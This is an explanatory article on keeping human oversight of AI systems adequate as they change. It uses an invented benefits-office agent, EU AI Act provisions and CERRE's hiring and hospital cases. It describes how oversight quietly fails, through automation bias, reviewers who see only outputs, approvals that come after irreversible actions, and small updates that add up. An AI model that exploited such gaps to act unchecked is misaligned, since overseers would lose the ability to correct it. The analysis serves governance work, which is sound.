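# Revising human oversight of AI as systems, uses and organisations change

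## What an oversight requirement contains and what it takes for granted

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system produces or does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Organisations usually define this work in an oversight requirement, a written rule that states what people must check, when they must check it, what information and authority they have, and what record they must keep. A hospital may require a radiologist to confirm every finding that software marks on a scan. A bank may let software block suspicious payments and have staff review them the next morning. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

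An oversight requirement is written for a particular system, task and staff. Later, the supplier updates the system, a second department starts using it, an experienced reviewer leaves, or an unforeseen error turns up. Staff can go on following the requirement exactly while it protects less and less. Reassessment means checking whether the requirement still fits and changing it if it does not. This starts with knowing what the requirement contains and which facts each part depends on.

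### Definition and layers

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose one that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

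Oversight in this sense must be deliberate. A clerk who happens to spot a mistake is not an overseer, because nobody gave her the job, the training or the power to act. Oversight is also tied to a specific task, so it needs to be considered separately for each kind of work the same software does. And because effectiveness is judged by harm, a department can follow its own rule every day and still have ineffective oversight.

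Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define oversight more narrowly. They reserve "control" for measures that act before or during the system's operation, and use "oversight" for review after the fact and for governance. By their definitions, a person who approves each output exercises control rather than oversight. The broader sense of "oversight", which the AI Act shares, covers both.

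Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people watch single outputs and halt, change or override them before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases together, often over days or weeks, and then retrain the system or change the task or the organisation around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer, for instance, might order retraining on the basis of patient reports. One person can hold roles in several layers. A radiologist who overrides a wrong output and also reports that the same error keeps returning contributes to both the real-time and the systemic layer. If a requirement covers only the real-time layer, reviewers may keep correcting the same mistake without anyone investigating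 its cause.

### An invented example: the benefits office

This example and its figures are invented. A city benefits office uses an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The agent reads residents' messages, drafts replies from the office's published guidance, and sends each reply after a person approves it. It drafts 400 replies a day, which two reviewers divide between them. They spend 1.5 minutes on each draft, and each reviewer has 6 working hours a day for the task.

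The reviewers therefore need 400 × 1.5 = 600 minutes a day. They have 2 × 6 × 60 = 720 minutes, so the work fills 83% of their time. In the remaining 120 minutes, they could review 80 more drafts at the same pace. Alternatively, they could keep to 400 drafts and let each review take an average of up to 1.8 minutes. Each later change to the invented office is applied separately to these baseline figures.

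The two reviewers make up the office's real-time layer. Its systemic layer would be someone who reads a month of corrected drafts and notices, say, that the agent keeps quoting last year's income limit. The compliance layer would include a legal officer who checks whether the replies meet the city's duties towards applicants.

### Prior approval, live monitoring and later review

The office uses prior approval, in which an action waits until a person allows it. In live monitoring, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can step in. In later review, people check all completed actions or a sample of them. Many systems combine these methods. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, describes agents that run alone under normal conditions and stop to ask a person when an action involves sensitive data, cannot be undone,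 or comes with low confidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers also oversee their agents before handing over a task, by setting limits and drafting plans with them.

The timing of human review determines what the reviewer can know and do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan sees different information from someone who inspects the finished result, and that the two kinds of review involve different delays and workloads. If an agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, the reviewer learns about the action but has no control over it.

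Later review suits errors that somebody can repair at an acceptable cost. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which staff sometimes discover after the payment but in time to reverse it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that reversal needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions. It also casts doubt on whether people can effectively monitor agents that act at superhuman speed and scale. A person monitoring live must understand a problem and react before the damage is done, and some systems leave too little time for that.

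Prior approval does not guarantee careful review, even though it looks like the strictest choice. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that the quality of review can fall when approval requests become too frequent or reviewers are under time pressure. People also cannot approve every step when agents carry out long chains of actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which recommends placing human decisions where an action's risk, sensitivity or irreversibility warrants them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that the software can reduce delays by continuing with steps that do not depend on the action awaiting approval.

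These arguments are mostly based on design. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* acknowledges that how often people should intervene is still an open question, especially when one operator supervises many agents at once.

### The parts of a requirement and the assumption behind each

Manheim and Homewood propose a form for documenting any method of supervising AI. It has entries for the method, its timing, the risks it addresses, people's role, the conditions that make it feasible, the ways it can fail, and the plan for reviewing it. The feasibility entry is the unusual one, because whoever fills in the form must write down the method's assumptions. Gaube and colleagues offer a longer template with more detail on the overseers' skills, powers and place in the organisation.

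The benefits office's rule has seven parts, and each part depends on something that can stop being true.

- What people check: the text of each draft. This assumes that mistakes show in the text. They often do not, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which holds that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. A fluent reply can rest on a rule that lapsed last month.
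- When: before the reply leaves the office. The assumption is that the agent does nothing of consequence until a reviewer has approved the draft.
- Who: two reviewers who know the benefits rules. The office takes for granted that they will stay, that residents will go on asking about matters they know, and that each of them feels responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would dissolve between the two.
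- With what information: the resident's message, the draft and the published guidance. Reviewers can judge a draft only if they see whatever the agent drew on to write it.
- In what time: 1.5 minutes on average. Both the number of drafts and their difficulty have to stay roughly where they were.
- With what authority: reviewers may edit a draft, reject it, or stop the agent. This works if they can use that power without being punished for it. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, and a reviewer under such a target has the authority on paper only.
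- What record: the draft, the decision, the reviewer's name and the time. The assumption is that someone investigating a complaint could work out from these entries what went wrong. A log that reads "approved" 400 times a day cannot distinguish a careful reading from a click.

The table shows how four kinds of change undermine these assumptions.

| Change | Example at the benefits office | Assumptions that fail |
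|---|---|---|
| New agent action | The agent may now also update a resident's address in the office's records. | Reading the draft no longer covers everything the agent does. If the update takes effect before approval, the timing fails too, and the power to edit a reply does not restore the old address. |
| New data source | The agent starts using residents' payment records. | Reviewers may see a figure in the reply without the record behind it. Looking the figure up takes longer than 1.5 minutes allows, and the log does not show which record the agent read. |
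| New department | The housing department uses the agent for questions about rent support. | The reviewers do not know the housing rules, the number of drafts rises, and it may be unclear who can stop the agent for both departments. |
| New type of incident | A resident receives a correct reply that contains another resident's details. | Reviewers were checking whether the answer was right, so this error was not on their list. The record has no category for it, and nobody can count earlier cases. |

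A requirement can fail in this way when people use a system differently, even if the software stays the same. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that is safe only if someone on board can take over in heavy rain or after a sensor fault. That condition is no longer met when the owner sends children in the car alone. Another car pulls over and waits for instructions when it has a fault, which works only if somebody notices. If the car is making a delivery with nobody inside, it may be that no one notices.

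### Automation bias

The assumption that reviewers are really reading the drafts can weaken without any particular event. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer at the benefits office who has approved several hundred good drafts in a row has little reason to expect a fault in the next one, and she has only a minute and a half to look for one. The approval record does not show when her attention drops.

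Gaube and colleagues connect this with a slower problem. People are poor at sustaining attention through long periods of passive monitoring. Those who rely on an AI system also get less practice at the work, so they can lose the expertise they need to oversee the system. The evidence Gaube and colleagues cite for this loss of skill includes an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. As the system improves, its overseers have fewer chances to stay competent. An organisation may then have what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

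### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The city that runs the benefits office is a deployer. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

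Paragraph 3 sets the central standard, that oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 requires the system to enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and bring the system to a safe halt. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

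Paragraph 3 implies that a change in any of the three factors can make an adequate requirement inadequate. For example, letting the benefits agent alter records raises its autonomy, giving it access to payment data raises the risk to privacy, and moving it to the housing department changes its context of use. Article 14 does not state this consequence for deployers, and it sets no date or event at which they must review their oversight. The inference rests on the standard itself and on the words "in use". Recital 73, the Act's explanatory passage on oversight, supports it by referring to addressing impacts over the system's lifecycle. Elsewhere, the Act attaches legal consequences to a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose.

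The European Commission's *Article 26* page, whose text predates the amendments of July 2026, sets out separate duties for deployers. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules take effect on these dates:

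- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A high-risk system that enters service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the transitional article reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, however, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

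Whether the benefits agent would be high-risk depends on what its replies contain. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a system as high-risk if it assesses a person's eligibility for benefits or recommends a decision on it. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an individual application is also high-risk, because its answers influence the decision. A system that only tells staff which office should handle an application is not. The page has no example of an agent that drafts replies to residents. By these standards, a reply about which form to use seems harmless, but a reply telling a resident that she does not qualify comes close to assessing eligibility. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises them, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so the two reviewers'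 approval would not be enough to exempt the agent.

### Oversight as a lasting capability

An organisation can treat oversight as a lasting capability, which it has to staff, measure, empower and pay for as long as the system runs. It can also treat oversight as a control that it installs once, by buying software with an approval button, training the first reviewers and filing the rule. The assumptions listed above suggest why the second approach does not last, because staff, workloads and systems all change after the control is installed.

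Staffing includes training as well as filling the two positions. Gaube and colleagues call for deliberate investment in training overseers and maintaining their skills over the long term, since the daily work may erode them. Measurement has to show whether oversight finds and corrects errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, and considers an approval step alone insufficient. At the benefits office, these measures would include the catch rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that reviewers detect. Manheim and Homewood similarly want someone to oversee the oversight, with routine checkpoints that the organisation sets while it is still planning the system.

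Oversight needs authority at two levels. Reviewers need the power to stop a bad reply, and someone above them needs the power to change the rule, add staff or suspend the agent. Without that person, reviewers can report a recurring fault and nobody will fix it, yet they may take the blame when it causes harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

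Oversight also depends on having enough staff time. Approving drafts takes the benefits office 10 staff hours a day, which leaves 2 hours for reviewers to train, report patterns and test their own accuracy. A manager who sees 83% utilisation as room for 80 more drafts would use up those 2 hours. *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that oversight can take enough resources to undermine the reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. That is a fair objection to some deployments, but it does not make a less demanding form of oversight adequate where the risk remains the same.

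### The case for stable rules

There are strong reasons not to revise oversight rules often. Reviewers who spend a minute and a half on each draft work largely from habit, and every revision disrupts habits that took weeks to form. Stable rules are also easier to audit. If the benefits office keeps one rule from January to December, an auditor can compare the months, and a rise in corrections probably reflects a change in the agent or the incoming messages. If the office uses five versions in a year, the auditor must first establish which version applied to each reply, and then consider whether the latest wording caused the rise. A requirement that is always open to revision is also easy for the organisation to loosen when the backlog is long.

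The benefits of stability depend on the assumptions still holding. A well-practised check of a draft's wording will not catch an address that the agent has changed in a database, and an auditor who confirms that staff followed the rule 400 times a day has confirmed very little. The organisation can keep most of the benefits by separating the rule from the procedure for reopening it. It dates each version of the rule and writes down in advance the triggers, meaning the events, measured thresholds or dates that oblige it to review the rule. Reviewers can learn that procedure once, and auditors can test it every year, even when the rule has changed.

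The objection still holds against needless revision. Each new version takes training time and interrupts a series of measurements, so when a change in the system affects none of the seven assumptions, there is good reason to record that and leave the rule as it is.

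## Noticing a change and deciding how much to re-examine

An event, a measured threshold or a date can trigger a re-examination. An event, such as a new permission for the agent, works as a trigger only if somebody knows it has happened. A threshold can reveal a change that nobody reported, but only if the change affects a number the organisation collects. A scheduled review catches whatever the other two missed, though perhaps months late. A sound procedure uses all three because relying on only one leaves gaps.

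### Events, thresholds and dates

Event triggers work best when they describe something a person can recognise without judging its importance, such as "someone gives the agent access to a new database". If the trigger is "a significant change", the person who wants the change decides whether anyone else looks at it. At the invented benefits office, the list of triggers might include a supplier's notice of a new model, a request from another department, a reviewer's resignation and a complaint about a wrong reply.

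A threshold needs a number to track and a limit for it. Reviewing 400 drafts takes 600 of the 720 minutes that the office's reviewers have each day. If the office sets the limit at 90% of their time, or 648 minutes, the trigger fires at 432 drafts a day, before the reviewers have to hurry.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, needs more care because it varies by chance. Suppose the office's reviewers normally change or reject 6% of 400 drafts a day, or 24. If every draft has the same independent chance of needing correction, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 4.7 drafts. Limits three standard deviations from the average are then about 10 and 38 drafts a day. Over a five-day week of 2,000 drafts, the average is 120, the standard deviation is about 10.6, and the limits are about 88 and 152.

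If the rate rises to 8%, the reviewers correct 32 drafts a day, which is within the daily limits, but 160 a week, which is outside the weekly ones. The office therefore needs the daily count to detect sudden failures and the weekly count to detect smaller shifts. Real corrections tend to cluster, since one outdated guidance page can cause errors in many drafts at once, so the office should set its final limits from several weeks of its own records. It also needs a lower limit, because a falling override rate may mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading closely, and somebody has to look at the drafts to find out which.

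Scheduled reviews work well for slow changes and changes the office can predict. The office might reassess everything once a year and also check the requirement each spring, just before new benefit rates take effect.

### Changes that nobody announces

To notice an unannounced change, an organisation needs a record of how things stood when it last assessed the system. The office would write down the model and its version, the settings and standing instructions, the agent's permissions and data sources, the departments and topics it serves, and the reviewers and their workload. Someone would then compare this record with the current state at fixed intervals.

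A supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. If the software displays a version number, the office can log it. The office can also keep a fixed set of, say, 50 past messages with agreed answers and run them through the agent every week. The wording of the drafts will vary between runs, so staff compare the facts in them, such as the income limit, the deadline and the form to use. A few initial runs show how much the results normally vary. If the agent usually gets 48 to 50 answers right and then gets 43, something has changed, though it may be the guidance rather than the model.

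Changes to settings are easier to find if the software logs them and only named people can make them. Permissions need a separate check because they can grow indirectly. For example, an agent that works through a staff account gains access to new folders whenever the IT department extends that account's access. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026), a law-firm article, advises organisations to document an agent's access permissions, delegated authority and approval requirements. Staff can then compare that document each month with a list of what the agent can currently access.

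New uses often start with staff trying to save time. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Nobody has decided to introduce a hiring system, but human resources staff ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills and degrees. They still rank the candidates themselves. In a similar example, university teachers use an assistant to write sample solutions and then grade students' answers against them by hand. CERRE finds it unclear in both cases whether the use is close enough to a high-risk purpose for the legal duties to apply.

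Regularly reading a sample of requests from the software logs and sorting them by purpose can reveal some of this. Asking staff what they now use the system for takes less work and may turn up uses outside the sample, but people will answer honestly only if they do not expect to be punished for it. With agents, even a full survey of staff may miss a new use. CERRE notes that an agent connected to an organisation's information systems may take actions that contribute to a high-risk purpose even though no one deployed it for that purpose.

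### Notice from suppliers

A supplier usually knows about a new model before its customers do, so the simplest way for customers to find out is a contract that requires the supplier to tell them. Legal 500 warns that a supplier may substitute a model, extend its access to customer information or switch on features that the customer never reviewed. Existing contracts may not give the customer adequate notice or a meaningful right to assess the change.

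According to CERRE, the EU's AI Act contains little on how the companies involved in an AI system should notify one another of modifications. The Act does not appear to require a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and it leaves open whether providers must monitor how customers use their systems.

A useful notice clause would settle at least these points:

- Which changes require notice, including changes by the supplier's own model supplier.
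- How far ahead the notice must arrive. The office needs enough time to run its test messages and, if necessary, retrain its reviewers.
- What the notice must contain. "Performance improvements" tells the office nothing that it can act on, whereas the old and new version numbers, the test results and the known weaknesses do.
- What the customer may do in response, such as trying the new version first, postponing it or returning to the old one.
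- How the supplier handles urgent security fixes, which may have to go out before the notice.

Legal 500 also recommends keeping suppliers' notices together with the resulting review decisions. Small customers may be unable to negotiate any of these terms. They then depend more on their own test messages and have more reason to choose a supplier that lets them stay on a fixed version.

### Four layers of change

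CERRE sorts the changes that can affect a high-risk system's risks into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the organisation. It proposes this typology for use in official guidance on the AI Act. The typology is also useful for maintaining oversight, because the people who first learn of a change tend to differ from layer to layer.

| Layer | Examples from CERRE | Who probably knows first | What to check first in the oversight requirement |
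|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training on different data; the ability to handle new kinds of data, such as video | The supplier | Whether reviewers still know which errors to expect |
| System | New software tools or data sources; revised standing instructions that unlock new capabilities | The supplier or the IT department | Whether reviewers see everything the system does and uses |
| Safeguards | Reconfigured filters; different safety thresholds | The supplier or whoever manages the settings | Whether reviewers now receive errors that the software used to block |
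| Organisation | Changes to human oversight; a transfer of control between provider and deployer | Managers and human resources | Whether the reviewers have the time, knowledge and authority they need |

The safeguards row is easy to overlook. If the office's software stops filtering out drafts that contain bank details, the agent's drafts don't change, but the reviewers become the only check on that error. The last row includes oversight itself, so under CERRE's typology, cutting the office's reviewers from two to one can change the system's risk profile even though the software is the same.

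### Three outcomes and the questions that separate them

Once somebody has noticed a change, the organisation can record it and leave the requirement alone, re-examine the affected parts, or reassess everything. These questions lead to one of the three:

1. Does anyone know what changed? If the supplier will not explain and tests do not show it, the organisation assumes that everything is affected until it has evidence to narrow the question.
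2. Has the change altered the system's purpose, the people it affects, the worst harm it could plausibly cause, or the chance of undoing that harm? If so, the organisation reassesses everything.
3. Does the change make any assumption behind the requirement false or doubtful? If not, the organisation records the change and the reason for leaving the rule as it is.
4. Can the organisation name the affected parts and explain why the others still hold? If so, it re-examines those parts. If it cannot, it reassesses everything.

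Every comparison is with the last full assessment. The second question comes before the third because, when the purpose changes, every existing assumption can still seem true even though the requirement omits a risk that nobody previously had reason to consider.

Suppose the supplier changes the closing line of the office's replies. The purpose, harm and assumptions stay the same, so the office records the change in a few lines, with the date, the evidence and the name of the person who decided. If the council publishes much longer guidance on disability benefits, reviewers may need some training and more than 1.5 minutes for those drafts. The office then re-examines the parts of the requirement that cover time, staffing and information, and leaves the rest. If the agent begins telling residents whether they qualify for a benefit, a mistake can cost someone money they are entitled to, so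 the office needs to reassess the whole requirement.

The person who asks for a change should not be the only one to answer these questions. The change should wait until the organisation has an answer. If it has already happened, the organisation can return to the earlier version or apply stricter checks in the meantime.

### The EU test for substantial modification

The AI Act uses a narrower test to decide when a changed high-risk system needs a new legal assessment. It starts from the conformity assessment, the process by which a provider shows that its system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. Article 3(23), whose definition the page *Article 96* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, treats a change as a substantial modification when these conditions are met:

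- The change happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 25(1)(b), a third party that makes such a modification becomes the provider, with a provider's duties, as long as the system remains high-risk. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk also becomes a provider. CERRE's example is a company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general-purpose system. The company becomes a provider because of the new purpose, even if it has not changed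 the underlying technology. The benefits office could also become a provider if it reconfigured its agent to recommend decisions on eligibility.

The amended Act then requires the original provider to help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. This duty does not apply if the original provider expressly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a city planning such a change should read the supplier's terms first.

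The exemption for planned changes appears in two places. The definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. Article 43(4) adds a specific rule for systems that continue to learn in use. If the provider determined the changes in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation, they are not substantial modifications. CERRE stresses that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. It also points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment, because a broad one leaves fewer later changes to reassess.

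The line between a routine update and a substantial modification is still vague. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on it but sets no deadline. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission said it would develop them during 2026. It does not appear to have published them by late November 2026. CERRE was still calling them forthcoming in June, and a Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists them among the expected guidelines without a date. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* of 24 November, Uuk (2026) reports a different consultation but no guidelines on substantial modification.

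Technical standards so far give providers little help in judging whether an update affects compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and that the rest were still in development.

According to Legal 500, the separate test for a significant design change applies to each type and model of system already in service when the high-risk rules take effect. An organisation that expects to rely on this rule should keep a record of the design as it stood when the rules took effect.

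A change can fall below all these legal thresholds and still require new oversight. The test for substantial modification concerns the provider's assessment of the system, but the oversight needed also depends on who reviews the work and how much time they have. A planned update is exempt by definition, yet it may produce errors that the reviewers have never seen. The test also doesn't apply to the many systems that are not high-risk.

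Article 27 of the Act imposes one such duty on certain deployers, including public bodies, that use high-risk systems listed in Annex III. They must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that they must update the information when they consider that any of the elements listed in the article, which include their human oversight measures, has changed. From 2 December 2027, a city that moved a high-risk benefits system from prior approval to later review would have to update its assessment, even if the provider had changed nothing.

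### A hiring system and four variants

CERRE discusses the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to screen job applications. The system's conformity assessment covers ranking candidates against a competency profile for entry-level shop jobs. Later, the human resources department reconfigures the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the original model was neither trained nor validated on, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings.

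CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. The retailer would then become the provider. Oversight needs a full reassessment either way, because the system has a new purpose and affects people who already work for the company. A recruiter who could check an application against a job description may be unable to tell whether a low attendance score reflects poor reliability or a period of illness.

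CERRE then changes one thing about the case at a time. In the first variant, the retailer extends the system to all its job roles without adding data or features. The legal position is ambiguous because the system's purpose has expanded but still falls within a single use listed in the Act. The decision procedure points to a full reassessment of oversight. The system now affects applicants for accounting and management jobs, and the original assessment did not test how well it ranks them. The reviewers may also know too little about those jobs to notice a bad ranking.

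In the second variant, the department periodically retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications. The model still uses the same kind of data, but differences in its performance between demographic groups may change slightly. A reviewer reading one application at a time could not see this, so the retailer has to re-examine what it checks and compare results between groups after each retraining. If it has already planned that comparison and set limits for the results, it can simply record a retraining whose results stay within those limits.

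In the third variant, the department uses the vendor's controls to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This involves no new code or data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lower cut-off raises the shortlist from 100 candidates to 160 and that a recruiter spends 5 minutes on each. The work grows from 500 to 800 minutes. The lower cut-off may also bring in good candidates who would have been rejected unseen, while the new weights may push others out. The retailer should re-examine the reviewers' time and find a way to check rejected applications. The vendor won't send a notice about the change, because the department made it itself.

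In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, and this significantly affects the accuracy of the system's predictions. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated. The retailer should plan a full reassessment, because a new model can alter any ranking. Even if average accuracy improves, the remaining errors may fall on different candidates, and the reviewers' sense of where to look for errors will be out of date. The retailer could narrow the reassessment if tests on past applications show that the change affects only particular roles.

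### How one hospital system's update disturbs others

So far, each change has affected the system in which it happened. CERRE's hospital case shows that this need not be so. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and each one performs acceptably by itself:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give and takes the risk score from System A into account.
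- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm when they deteriorate. It uses tighter alarm limits for patients whom System A has classed as high-risk and looser ones for the rest, to spare staff unnecessary alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of System C's estimates.

The provider of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change control plan declared in advance covers the update, so the update probably does not count as a substantial modification. But Systems B and C now receive scores that are distributed differently from those used to validate them, so System C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

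Suppose, for illustration, that System A used to class 30 of 100 patients as high-risk and the other 70 as low-risk, with an average complication rate of 2% in the low-risk class. After the update, it moves 10 patients with an average rate of 5% into the low-risk class, which now has 80 patients and an average rate of (70 × 2% + 10 × 5%) ÷ 80, or about 2.4%. The individual scores may be more accurate than before, but System C's looser limits were chosen for a healthier group. The 10 reclassified patients may therefore have to deteriorate further before an alarm sounds, and a nurse who is reassured by the lack of an alarm will respond later. If System D then uses the same estimates, the error can also influence who gets an intensive care bed.

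A review of System A alone would show a successful, planned improvement. To catch the wider effect, the hospital has to list which systems and staff use each system's output, and treat a change in one system as a reason to re-examine all the others on its list. Before accepting the update, it could run the old and new versions of System A on data from recent patients, count how many patients are classified differently, and check which of System C's alarms would have come later. The hospital is better placed to do this than any of the four vendors because it sees the whole chain. CERRE acknowledges that in such cases it is not obvious where the substantial modification lies or how to divide responsibility.

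### Small changes add up

If each version is compared only with the previous one, a large change can get through in small steps. Suppose the benefits office re-examines its reviewers' time whenever an update makes proper review of a draft take at least 10% longer. The supplier then releases four updates that each add another 5%, perhaps because the drafts get slightly longer or cite more rules.

| Updates since the last full assessment | Minutes needed a day | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the last full assessment |
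|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | – | – |
| 1 | 630 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 662 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 695 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 729 | 5% | 22% |

If the office compares each update only with the one before, the increase it measures never reaches its 10% limit. After the fourth update, the reviewers need 729 minutes a day but have only 720, so they must fall behind or read less carefully. If the office instead compares each update with the last full assessment, the increase passes the limit at the second update, when it is 10.25% and the reviewers still have almost an hour a day to spare.

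Small changes can also combine in ways that no single measurement shows. One update might let the agent read residents' payment records, and a later one might let it attach files to its replies. Someone reviewing only the second update would ask about the size and format of attachments. They would have to compare the agent with the original system to see that it can now send one resident's payment record to another resident.

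The reference point should therefore move only after a full assessment. When the office re-examines one part of its requirement, it updates the reference point for that part only. CERRE suggests a similar safeguard for the AI Act, a periodic check of whether minor updates together amount to a substantial modification. It presents this as an option for the Commission's AI Office, to be weighed against the extra compliance work.

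### Rules that work differently

Organisations can borrow from how other safety rules handle change. US chemical plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous substances must follow the management of change rule in 29 CFR 1910.119(l). It covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", one that meets the original design specification. Before any other change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the necessary changes to operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train workers whose tasks are affected before the changed process starts up. Another part of the regulation requires employers to revalidate their analysis of the plant's hazards at least every five years, whether or not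 anything has changed.

Under this rule, a plant reviews every change that is not a replacement in kind, while the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only for changes that cross a threshold. If the benefits office adopted the chemical plants' rule, a new language model would rarely qualify as a replacement in kind, because few customers have a specification detailed enough to check the new model against.

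Under the US aviation rule 14 CFR 5.51, airlines and other organisations that must run a safety management system have to analyse risks when they introduce a new system, revise an existing one or develop operating procedures. They must also do so when monitoring reveals a new hazard or a safety measure that does not work, so an airline may have to start a review even though it has changed nothing. Under an equivalent rule, the benefits office would have to reopen its requirement if a test showed that reviewers were missing half of the agent's errors.

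The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes in advance. Its guidance on AI software asks for a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes is similar, but for most of the uses listed in Annex III the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and it may be easier to persuade than an outside reviewer because it wants to make the change.

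Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, bases human involvement on the possible effects of a decision. Officials complete a questionnaire that places a system on one of four impact levels. The system may make decisions without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change, so a change that raises the impact level can require more human involvement.

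Officials get a clearer answer from the Canadian approach than from the AI Act's requirement that oversight be commensurate with risk. But a system can change a good deal without moving to another level. If the benefits office used such a scale, doubling the number of drafts might leave the level unchanged but make careful review impossible.

### The cost of reassessment

The main objection to all this is that it takes too much time. CERRE argues that frequent updates are part of how developers build and maintain AI systems, and that too broad a reading of substantial modification would discourage them from making improvements. It wants routine changes generally to stay outside the regime. CERRE received support or input for its series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, although the paper attributes its views to the author alone.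 The objection still has force, because an organisation that postpones a security fix or a more accurate model to avoid the paperwork makes its system less safe.

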